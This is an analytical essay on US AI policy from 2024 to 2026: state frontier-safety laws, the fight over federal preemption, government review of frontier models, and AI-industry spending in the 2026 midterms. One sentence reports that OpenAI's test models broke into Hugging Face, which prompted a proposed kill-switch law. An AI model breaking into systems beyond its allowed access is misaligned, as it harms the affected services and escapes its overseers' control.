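The opponents removed almost every duty that would have restricted what a company could do with a model. Under the three laws, a developer has to explain how it handles the risk of catastrophe and follow that explanation, but no regulator can keep the model off the market because the explanation is poor. The penalties are also much smaller. A company that spent $1 billion on computing for a model could have owed $100 million for a first violation of SB 1047, but it can owe at most $1 million for a violation of SB 53.

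Anthropic warned in August 2024 that transparency alone might let companies "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face nothing worse than public disapproval. That warning applies fairly well to SB 53, which Anthropic still endorsed. Brookings notes that much of the law codifies what the major companies already claim to do. This has some value because a company can no longer quietly abandon its plan when a competitor gets ahead, but the law requires little of a company whose plan was weak to begin with.

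Open developers benefited from the settlement. They no longer faced a shutdown requirement or possible responsibility for other people's modifications, and they can meet most of the remaining duties before publishing. Cloud companies avoided having to run checks on their customers.

Supporters kept the compute threshold. Newsom had given it as his main reason for the veto, but a year later he signed a law with the same threshold of 10^26 operations and a revenue test that focuses its main duties even more on the biggest companies. Objections to cost and liability changed the law, but the objection to counting operations and the free-market objection to regulating development at all had almost no effect. R Street Institute still lists the RAISE Act among the ten worst state AI policies.

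Newsom may instead have vetoed the bill for political reasons. He was widely expected to run for president, many of California's richest donors work in technology, and the veto put him on the side of Pelosi and most of Silicon Valley. He later signed SB 53, so it is hard to believe that the threshold was his deciding objection, unless the experts changed his mind. The veto message also looks as if he was searching for reasons. TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill* reports Wiener's complaint that Newsom faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough.

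This explanation probably accounts for a good deal of what happened in September 2024. An ambitious governor with different donors might well have signed the bill. But the explanation overlaps with the lobbying more than it seems to, since the campaign worked partly by making it politically damaging to sign. It also can't explain the June and August amendments, which Wiener accepted before the bill reached Newsom, or why Hochul, who had different voters to please, insisted on much the same settlement in New York.

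The passage of the Illinois law suggests that the position of the leading laboratories matters a great deal. PulseAugur's *Illinois passes landmark AI safety law, supported by OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI wanted similar laws in other states so that the rules would match. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), considers the three laws a national standard in practice, because companies release the same models everywhere. In 2024 OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, and Anthropic had worried that its compulsory audits might go wrong. Two years later both companies supported the Illinois bill, which required audits, and no member of the Illinois House voted against it.

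## The attempt to block state rules from Washington

Under a doctrine called preemption, a valid federal law overrides any state law that conflicts with it. Opponents who failed to keep compute thresholds out of laws in California, New York and Illinois could therefore ask Congress to override all three at once. Preemption has been their main legal strategy since 2025, but it has divided them because many conservatives who oppose AI rules also dislike orders from Washington.

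### One national market

The best argument for preemption is that a company trains one model and sells it everywhere. It can switch off a chatbot feature in one state, but it can't train the model differently for that state. If California restricts training, people in Texas get the restricted model too, though they have no vote in California. A single national law therefore makes more sense for rules on development than for rules on use. Fifty sets of rules would also be harder for a small company to follow than for a large one.

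Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, said that "AI doesn't understand state borders" (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Trump’s ‘big, beautiful’ bill could block states from regulating AI*). OpenAI's Sam Altman told senators the same month that a patchwork of state rules would significantly impair his company's work.

Critics of preemption usually reply that Congress had nothing to replace the state rules it would remove. When Congress barred states from regulating airline fares and routes in 1978, the Federal Aviation Administration continued to regulate safety. No federal agency had a comparable duty to oversee AI models in 2025. Differences between state laws were also a smaller problem for frontier developers than those companies suggested, since the three state laws that later passed impose much the same requirements. The complaint is fairer when applied to state laws on hiring software,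 deepfakes and chatbots.

### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 House Republicans added a clause to President Trump's tax and spending bill that would have barred states and localities for ten years from enforcing almost any law regulating AI. Adam Thierer had proposed such a pause the year before and called it a "learning period", a phrase Senator Ted Cruz of Texas adopted. The clause exempted state laws whose main purpose was to make AI easier to deploy, so Montana's right-to-compute act, then a month old, would have stayed in force.

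Ten years is a long learning period, because the training compute of leading models had been doubling about every six months and at that pace would grow a millionfold in a decade.

A House committee approved the clause 29 to 24, according to IAPP's *Proposed federal moratorium on US state level AI regulation passes House committee*. The full House passed the bill 215 to 214 on May 22, after limiting the clause to systems in interstate commerce and exempting criminal penalties (IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*). Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, later said she had not known about the clause and would have voted against the whole bill because of it, which would have been enough to defeat the bill.

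Republicans were using a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes. The procedure excludes provisions that are not mainly about the budget, and Senator John Cornyn of Texas doubted that the ban qualified. Cruz therefore made the ban a condition of new federal broadband money, so a state that wanted a share would have to stop enforcing its AI laws.

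The coalition then broke up because of opposition from the right. Dozens of state attorneys general from both parties had already objected, including South Carolina's Alan Wilson, a Republican, who called the clause federal overreach. In late June, 17 Republican governors led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas asked Congress to drop it. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri opposed it, and so did child-safety groups such as Common Sense Media, which wanted states to be free to regulate chatbots used by children.

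Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had the most influence on the outcome. Her state had passed the ELVIS Act in 2024 to protect singers' voices from AI imitation, with strong support from Nashville's country musicians, and a moratorium could have made it unenforceable. She and Cruz agreed on a five-year moratorium that exempted laws on children and performers, but only if those laws did not place an undue burden on AI. Child-safety and music groups thought that condition would nullify the exemptions, and Blackburn abandoned the deal within about a day. On July 1 she forced a vote to remove the clause, and the Senate agreed 99 to 1, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it.

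The margin exaggerates the opposition to the moratorium, because Cruz and other supporters voted to remove it once they had lost. The vote is also weak evidence of support for compute rules. The governors, parents and musicians were defending laws on deepfakes, child safety and the use of people's voices, and neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act was yet in force. Compute thresholds survived partly because the moratorium's drafters had put them in the same clause as much more popular laws.

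Republican leaders tried again in November, with the annual defense bill as the likely vehicle. *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025) notes that Trump endorsed the idea on social media a day after reporters learned of it. The final bill left it out.

### The December 2025 order

After Congress refused to block state AI laws, Trump tried to do so by executive order. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which he signed on December 11, assigned tasks to several agencies. The Justice Department would set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department would list "onerous" state laws, and states with such laws would lose access to leftover federal broadband money. The Federal Communications Commission would consider a national reporting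 standard, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would explain when federal consumer law overrides state AI law.

The order also directed officials to draft a bill for Congress that would leave in place state laws on child safety and most state rules on data centers. These exceptions suggest that the White House had learned from the defeat in July.

Alan Butler, head of the civil liberties group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), pointed out within days that a president can't repeal a state law, and he has repeated the point at each step since. The task force can only ask a judge to strike a law down, for instance by arguing that it burdens interstate commerce too heavily. That argument has been harder to win since 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California law against selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all of the pork sold in the state came from elsewhere.

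The agencies had achieved little by the following summer. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, found that only the Justice Department had met its deadline. Commerce had not published its list, and the communications commission could not begin until it did. This is not a hostile account, since Jung works for TechFreedom, a free-market think tank that favors federal oversight of AI.

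The task force's one success came in Colorado. Elon Musk's xAI sued in April 2026 over the state's AI Act, which required companies to guard against discrimination in automated decisions. The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, and the state agreed the same day to pause enforcement. In May Governor Jared Polis, who had already criticized the act for two years, signed a weaker law based mainly on notices to consumers. No court had ruled on whether the original act was constitutional, so other states can't tell from the case whether their own laws are at risk.

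In July the FTC asked for comments on a proposed statement that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with federal rules, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The theory is that a state forces a company to mislead its customers if it makes the company alter accurate answers. Even if a court accepted this theory, the ruling would hardly threaten a compute threshold, because counting operations does not change a model's answers.

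### A trade with Congress

By March 2026 the White House was again asking Congress for a statute. Blackburn, who had killed the moratorium, published her own draft that month, which would also override conflicting state laws. This was consistent with her statement in 2025 that states should keep their powers until Congress passed protections of its own.

The most serious attempt at a bargain came on June 4, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act. Their 269-page discussion draft offered the industry three years without state laws aimed at developing models. In return, the largest developers would accept federal duties on catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary* sets out what a company with more than $500 million in revenue would have to do:

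- publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, and follow it
- report a serious incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger
- hire a federally licensed auditor to check both its compliance and the quality of the plan
- pay up to $1 million a day for violations

On paper, this draft is stricter than California's law, which sets its maximum fine per violation and doesn't require a company's plan to be adequate. The complaint that Congress would remove state rules without replacing them does not apply to this draft.

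States would have kept general laws, such as those on fraud and negligence, and any law on how people use or deploy AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) cites a document from Trahan's office that lists the laws states would have lost, including a California law on disclosing training data. The document also says the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. The bill mostly spared the laws that had rallied governors and musicians, and its main target was now the laws that use compute thresholds.

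Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, objected that the draft would make federal law the upper limit on state regulation instead of a minimum that states could exceed. If a new danger appeared in the second year, a state could not regulate AI development in response, even if Congress did nothing. The draft's three-year limit weakens this objection, but Congress has extended temporary bans on state action before. In 1998 it barred new state taxes on internet access for three years, extended the ban several times, and made it permanent in 2016.

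In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but judged it harmful overall unless the preemption was narrowed. The heads of a teachers' union and a flight attendants' union gave it "a hard no".

Free-market and industry groups were unhappy too. NetChoice said the audits could expose trade secrets and private records, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called preemption itself a "non-starter". Jung thought compromise was necessary but expected the states to stay in charge because Congress was gridlocked. One problem with the strategy is that Democrats will not give up state laws without federal duties in return, and many free-market groups wanted preemption to avoid such duties.

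The draft also included support for open developers. It would have funded security work by the maintainers of important open-source software, required large laboratories to give those maintainers access to their models for that work, and supplied computing power to researchers and small companies. A few weeks later, the signers of the July 24 letter on open weights asked for the same kind of computing support.

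### Narrower versions

On July 23 the same sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, which kept the parts on frontier models. It defines its highest tier partly by spending on research and development. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, defended this as a way to leave start-ups alone. The preemption clause is also narrower and, according to Broadband Breakfast, would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. On November 19 Trahan went further and proposed "floor preemption", which would preserve state laws that protect people more than the federal law does.

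These changes in wording would determine whether state compute rules are blocked. The table shows how each version would affect SB 53 and the limit on research compute in California's proposed SB 27, assuming both were law.

| Version | SB 53's published safety plans | SB 27's cap on research compute |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, May 2025 | Blocked for ten years | Blocked for ten years |
| House draft, June 2026 | Blocked for three years, with similar federal duties instead | Blocked for three years |
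| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Unclear, because "new" might spare existing laws | Probably allowed, since a cap is not a reporting or audit rule |
| Trahan's proposal, November 2026 | Allowed where stricter than the federal law | Probably allowed |

The bill, which began as protection against state limits on AI, would thus allow the strictest proposed limit but might block the monthly reports that SB 27 would require to check compliance with that limit. I doubt anyone intended this, since SB 27 did not exist when the sponsors wrote the clause.

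Anthropic had its own version, a confidential bill it had been circulating in Congress, which Politico published on October 16. David Sacks attacked the draft's threshold of 10^25 FLOP as too broad. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reported that safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill in Congress. Anthropic's draft would not have required outside evaluators to have a license, and the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

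The bill would also have overridden some state laws, which was awkward for Anthropic because it had argued in the spring that preemption should be "construed narrowly" and that any doubt should favor the states. The company said the leaked wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The requirement to go to court deserves a better reception than it got. It resembles the safeguards the Supreme Court required of film censors in 1965, and Anthropic had recently seen what officials could do without such a requirement.

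### New powers in Washington

While Congress argued about state rules, the administration was taking more control of AI. Officials had spent months dismissing the risks, but Bullock dates a shift to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos and its hacking abilities.

Trump planned to sign an executive order on advanced AI models on May 21 but postponed it because he disliked parts of it. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, relays reports that Sacks and other technology leaders had called him before the postponement. The version he signed on June 2 asks developers to give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before a wider release. An earlier plan had allowed 90 days, according to Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity*. Models qualify based on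 classified tests of hacking ability, so a developer can't tell from its training compute whether the order applies.

The order is voluntary and, as quoted in Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". Despite this apparent win for the industry, on June 12, ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two strongest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Customers regained access to them on July 1. OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

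The Commerce Department took two products away from everyone for 19 days without a new statute, a published threshold or a court hearing. None of the three state laws would allow anything comparable. An October analysis in Lawfare described the overall arrangement as a de facto licensing system. I think that's right, at least for closed models, because a company that has seen a rival lose its best products for nearly three weeks will probably treat a voluntary review as compulsory.

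The review framework is also hard for outsiders to examine. The White House finished it in August, but The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about it. Defenders of open computing usually object to secret rules more than to strict ones, and free-market groups want a government to justify a restriction before imposing it. By either standard, a published threshold of 10^26 operations is better than an undisclosed test.

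After OpenAI's test models broke into Hugging Face in July, House members unveiled the AI Kill Switch Act, which would authorize the government to shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). The bill applies to models, though its name recalls the dispute over chips. An order under it would do little about weights that people had already downloaded.

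The FRONTIER Act, which came out the same week, contains a similar power. According to BillTrack50's summary, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict a frontier model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who cosponsors the bill, cited the OpenAI incident as the kind of event that should not stay behind closed doors. House members of both parties were now proposing to let the federal government suspend models, a year after the Republican-led House had voted to stop states from regulating AI at all.

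### December 2026 and the new Congress

Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that none of those bills had received a floor vote by September 17. The House had passed a bill on data centers' electricity costs the day before. Any bill that has not passed both chambers when this Congress ends on January 3 will expire and would have to be reintroduced.

| Measure | State in December 2026 |
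|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium | Dead since July 2025 |
| December 2025 order | In force, but no court had struck down a state AI law under it by late November |
| FTC statement on preemption | Still a proposal in late November |
| Great American AI Act | Never introduced as a whole; the FRONTIER Act took over its frontier provisions |
| FRONTIER Act | Under revision; expires on January 3 unless passed |
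| Anthropic's bill | Anthropic has promised to rewrite the preemption clause |
| June 2026 order | In force, with a review framework the government has not explained publicly |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Expires on January 3 unless passed |

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. Smith (2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*) expects the patchwork of state rules to remain but sees a chance of a federal standard. A clean ban on state rules failed under Republican control and now has almost no chance of passing. Valerie Foushee, the Democratic co-chair of a House commission on AI, had already denounced every attempt at preemption.

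Democrats can't write the law alone either, because they will need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate and Trump can veto the result. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) described the White House as skeptical of strict requirements on companies. Trahan's floor would make a deal harder, because companies would take on new federal duties and still have to follow California's rules. It would also leave much of the patchwork the industry complained about, since each state could still pass a stricter law.

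Someone would also have to decide which state laws are "more protective". A longer list of reportable incidents is easy to classify, but SB 27's cap is harder because its supporters expect it to reduce the risk of a catastrophe, while accelerationists think more people will die if research slows. Unless Congress defines the term, a company that wanted to escape the cap could argue in federal court that the cap is not "more protective".

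## Election spending for and against AI regulation in 2026

In August 2025, about eight weeks after the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws, investors and executives from the AI industry started Leading the Future to elect a Congress friendlier to the industry. It is a super PAC, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Supporters of regulation founded a rival group, Public First, a few months later.

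News reports often combine AI and cryptocurrency spending on the 2026 midterm elections, for a total of $250 million. *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, by the technology writer Molly White (2026), reports that crypto committees spent $170.5 million on 100 House and Senate seats and AI committees spent $79 million on 68. The two industries are easy to confuse because Andreessen Horowitz and its executives are major donors to the largest network in each, as Duong (2026) pointed out for the advocacy group Americans for Financial Reform. But the crypto committees mainly wanted favorable laws on digital assets. Only the $79 million was about AI, and supporters of more regulation spent a good part of it.

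### The donors

Four people gave Leading the Future nearly all of the $75.5 million it had raised by the end of March 2026. According to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each. The AI search company Perplexity gave $100,000. The tracker does not list OpenAI itself as a donor, although reporters often describe the money as OpenAI's.

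The super PAC Leading the Future mostly passes its money on to other political committees. Its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), the election filing for January to March, shows that it received $25 million from Andreessen Horowitz's management company and gave $10 million to other committees. It spent nothing on campaign advertising in its own name. Its affiliates run the advertising, with Think Big working in Democratic races and American Mission in Republican ones. A voter who wants to know who paid for a Think Big advertisement therefore has to trace the money through two committees. The network also includes a nonprofit, Build American AI, that does not have to name its donors.

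The nonprofit probably explains much of the gap between the network's announcements and its filings. In April, Leading the Future said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). That is nearly twice what the super PAC had reported. Citation Needed, White's publication, later reported that the network's super PACs had raised $80.8 million and spent $37.6 million.

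Public First also has an arm for each party and a nonprofit. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the company has given the nonprofit millions more on condition that none of the money goes to elections. The condition limits Anthropic's direct role, but with its policy work already funded, the network can ask other donors to pay for campaigns. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an anonymous tracker last updated in June, put Anthropic's gift at $20 million and reported another $30 million to the nonprofit from undisclosed sources, even though the group wants AI companies to be more transparent.

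The $79 million doesn't include Meta's own committees, which it set up mainly for state elections. The same tracker lists one for Texas and one for Illinois, which together had spent $1.9 million, and two larger funds of $45 million and $20 million that were still inactive. The $20 million fund was for California, whose legislature produces many of the strictest AI bills. That would be a very large sum in state legislative races, where candidates usually raise far less than candidates for Congress.

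### Punishing a few and befriending the rest

Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto’s Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026) reported that Leading the Future's donors copied a strategy that seemed to have worked for crypto in 2024. That year, crypto committees spent about $40 million to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a critic of the industry. The crypto network Fairshake claimed credit for his defeat, and other members of Congress presumably noticed, though Brown might have lost anyway in a state that Trump won by 11 points.

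A super PAC can't afford to attack every legislator who votes for an AI law. But if it ends one sponsor's career, a hundred others may decide that a bill most voters have never heard of isn't worth the risk. Threatening legislators this way costs the super PAC little as long as it rarely has to carry out the threat.

The committee also gives modest help to candidates who are almost certain to win. The money can't change the result, but the new member of Congress may remember it. In the first primaries of 2026, Leading the Future backed three winning Republicans, two in Texas and one in North Carolina. It spent $500,000 on Jessica Steinmann, a Texas candidate who also had Trump's endorsement. Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) described all three as almost sure to reach Congress because they were running in Republican seats. The North Carolina winner was apparently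 Laurie Buckhout, who lost in November.

In return, the network wants one national set of AI rules to replace state laws (Stan, 2026, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*). According to *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026), Leading the Future and Public First had spent more than $50 million in nearly 50 races by election day, and their advertisements largely avoided AI.

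Avoiding the subject of AI was sensible for Leading the Future, because few voters share its view that AI needs less regulation. Public First had the more popular position but also avoided the subject, probably because voters care more about the cost of living. Smaller groups did campaign on AI. Guardrails Alliance, which describes itself as workers and activists who want stronger rules, attacked candidates of both parties over their positions on AI. Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group, attacked Republicans' AI records in four states.

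### Alex Bores and New York's 12th district

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, co-wrote the state's RAISE Act. When he ran for Congress in Manhattan, Leading the Future made him its first target. The district is safely Democratic, so the primary on June 23, 2026, would effectively choose its next member of Congress.

Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Estimates of the total vary, probably because they include different committees. Sledge counted $21.3 million from the two networks, while *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) put the total at $27 million. Even the lower figure is 42% of what the networks spent on all primaries.

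The attack ads focused on Bores's former job at Palantir, a data company whose software is used by immigration agents. That was a good way to hurt a candidate in a Manhattan primary, but an odd choice for Leading the Future, since one of its donors, Joe Lonsdale, co-founded Palantir.

Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, another member of the Assembly. Leading the Future could count this as a success, but its advertisements may not have decided the race. Lasher had the support of Jerrold Nadler, the retiring congressman, and Bores's side lost despite spending nearly twice as much. The industry's investors had spent $8 million opposing Bores, but Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and wanted nothing to do with either network.

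They may still have wanted to make an example of Bores. If so, state legislators don't seem to have been very scared. Illinois' governor signed a stricter law than New York's the month after the primary, and California legislators introduced bills in December that go further. Some ambitious legislators may have decided not to sponsor such bills, which would be hard to detect. But the threat was less credible than crypto's, because Leading the Future had hardly attacked anyone else. In the summer, Citation Needed estimated that the network had spent about $8 million against Democrats and nothing against Republicans, so it had spent nearly all its attack money on one race.

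### A more cautious autumn

After New York, the networks largely stayed out of close races. By late October, only 5% of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general elections, according to Sledge. In March, Leading the Future planned to spend $125 million on the midterms. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that it still had $31 million in mid-July. The super PAC spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million.

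Campaign finance observers told Sledge that the industry had discovered how much people disliked AI. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a consumer group that opposes such spending, said the companies had underestimated public anger over data centers and the threat to jobs. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

Unpopularity is probably only part of the explanation. A group that wants allies in both parties has good reason to spend in primaries, where it can help a Democrat or a Republican without affecting which party controls Congress. In a close general election it has to choose between the parties, and if its candidate loses, it has made an enemy in the new Congress. That risk was greater in 2026 because Democrats looked likely to gain seats.

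### South Carolina

Leading the Future backed Republican Darline Graham for the Senate in South Carolina, the AI industry's largest bet on a competitive general election. Stan, in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, puts the spending by two of the network's committees at $4.8 million. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counted nearly $4.1 million, including money for Graham's primary runoff.

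More than half of Stan's total came from a new committee called Building the Future, which promotes data centers and began advertising only in mid-October. Transformer found that the committee had spent $2.51 million by December 1, all of it for Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, was calling her "Data Center Darline", so the committee's support may have hurt Graham more than it helped.

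Andrews became the first Democrat to win a Senate election in South Carolina since Fritz Hollings, who won in 1998 and later sponsored the failed bill on compulsory copy protection. Trump had carried the state by about 18 points in 2024. One late advertising campaign isn't enough to explain a loss of that size, and Democrats also took Senate seats in Kansas, Iowa and Texas. Comparing Graham's result with those of other Republicans on the same ballot could help separate the causes. If he did much worse than the party's candidate for governor, data centers might be part of the explanation, although the two candidates would also have differed in other ways.

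### Two ways to count wins

Super PACs often report how many of their candidates won. Leading the Future told Fox News in the spring that its "recent success across other primaries" had allowed it to expand. The most quoted figure after November came from the crypto super PAC Fairshake, which said it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races, about 92%.

By White's count in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favorites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of Fairshake's $154.5 million was spent backing candidates who lost.

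Both sets of figures can be correct because the first set is based on races and the second on dollars. Suppose a committee gives $150,000 to each of nine candidates who are sure to win and spends $5 million on a tenth, who loses. It can truthfully claim a 90% success rate even though 79% of its money went to the loser. Crypto and AI committees together roughly followed this pattern, spending only 18% of their money on the 61% of their contests in which the outcome was never in doubt.

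White's approach is better for judging whether the spending changed who sat in Congress, since money spent on a candidate who would have won anyway didn't affect the result. But her totals combine crypto and AI, so they aren't very informative about AI. She reported on November 4 that the two industries' committees had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by then, with $74.7 million spent on the losing side. About $64 million of that was spent by crypto against Sherrod Brown, who was running again in Ohio and won.

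The table shows only the AI money in those twelve races, from White's account. It includes money spent in the primaries.

| Race | AI money | Result in November |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.1 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| Michigan, Senate | $1 million from Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, for Mike Rogers | Rogers lost |
| Alabama, 2nd district | $960,000 from Public First for Rhett Marques | Marques lost |
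| Maine, Senate | $810,000 from Alliance for a Better Future for Susan Collins | Collins lost |
| North Carolina, 1st district | $509,000 from Leading the Future for Laurie Buckhout, $612,000 from Guardrails Alliance against her | Buckhout lost |
| Iowa, Senate | $171,000 from Alliance for a Better Future for Ashley Hinson | Hinson lost |
| Kansas, Senate | $81,000 for Roger Marshall | Marshall lost |
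| Colorado, 8th district | $977,000 from You Can Push Back, which favors AI regulation, for Manny Rutinel; $600,000 from Public First against Gabe Evans | Rutinel beat Evans |
| Nebraska, Senate | $263,000 from Public First for Pete Ricketts | Ricketts won |

These sums total about $10 million, roughly three quarters of which backed losing candidates. White's finding therefore holds for both AI camps, but only for about an eighth of what their committees spent. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", although it had backed a losing candidate in Alabama and had already lost the year's most expensive AI contest, in New York.

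A combined figure for AI money can also exaggerate the committees' preference for one party. White found that $50.2 million of the $79 million helped Democrats and $28.8 million helped Republicans, but nearly half of the Democratic share went to the primary between Bores and Lasher, where a Democrat was bound to win. Without that race, the AI committees divided their money almost evenly between the parties.

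Neither way of counting can establish whether the spending worked. Some winners in safe seats may vote for preemption out of gratitude, and some losing candidates might have done worse without the help.

### What the results mean for compute rules

The election is very weak evidence about what voters think of compute rules. Voters couldn't learn about training thresholds, open weights or chip tracking from advertisements that avoided AI. An Alliance for a Better Future advertisement in Kansas did promote AI and warned that Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would regulate it "for their benefit", but it didn't discuss any particular rule. A voter in South Carolina who disliked both data centers and Washington could have voted for Andrews without having heard of compute thresholds.

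The national result also makes individual races hard to interpret. Democrats won majorities in both chambers (Hallas, 2026, *DNC chair says 'big tent' take in midterm sweep could fuel 2028*), and Republicans lost many close races whether or not anyone from the AI industry had helped them. But voters rejected data centers directly in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan. This is strong evidence that voters oppose new data centers, but not that they support compute rules.

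The politicians most closely connected to AI rules had mixed results. Bores, who wrote a compute threshold into New York law, lost to another supporter of AI safety. Rutinel won his seat after sponsoring, with others, Colorado's law on automated decisions, which had no compute threshold and which the state later weakened. Bill Huizenga, the Michigan Republican who offered the June text of the Chip Security Act, lost despite Fairshake's support, but his defeat does not show that Michigan voters rejected chip tracking.

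Michigan's Senate race may be the best example for supporters of strict limits on AI. The winner, Democrat Abdul El-Sayed, called AI the most important issue of the election and wanted a ban on superintelligence and a Cabinet-level agency to regulate AI. But he presented AI mainly as a question of jobs and affordability, and other Democrats won similar races without making it central. His victory suggests that a candidate can support a ban and still win in a competitive state, but it doesn't prove that the position gained him votes.

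The Democratic victory made preemption, Leading the Future's main goal, less likely. Democrats were also on track to control the governorship and both legislative chambers in at least five battleground states, according to Hallas, and any of those states could copy the thresholds in California, New York or Illinois. Democratic control may not be essential, since the Illinois House passed its law with no votes against, but it would make stricter bills easier to pass.

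If Congress votes on preemption again in 2027, researchers could compare the votes of members whom Leading the Future backed in safe seats with those of members from the same party and similar districts who received no AI money. They would have to account for what each member said before the money arrived, because the network chose candidates who already favored a national framework. If the two groups then voted alike, the donations to safe seats would have bought very little influence. A large difference would mean that the industry had gained influence in an election that most observers thought it had lost.
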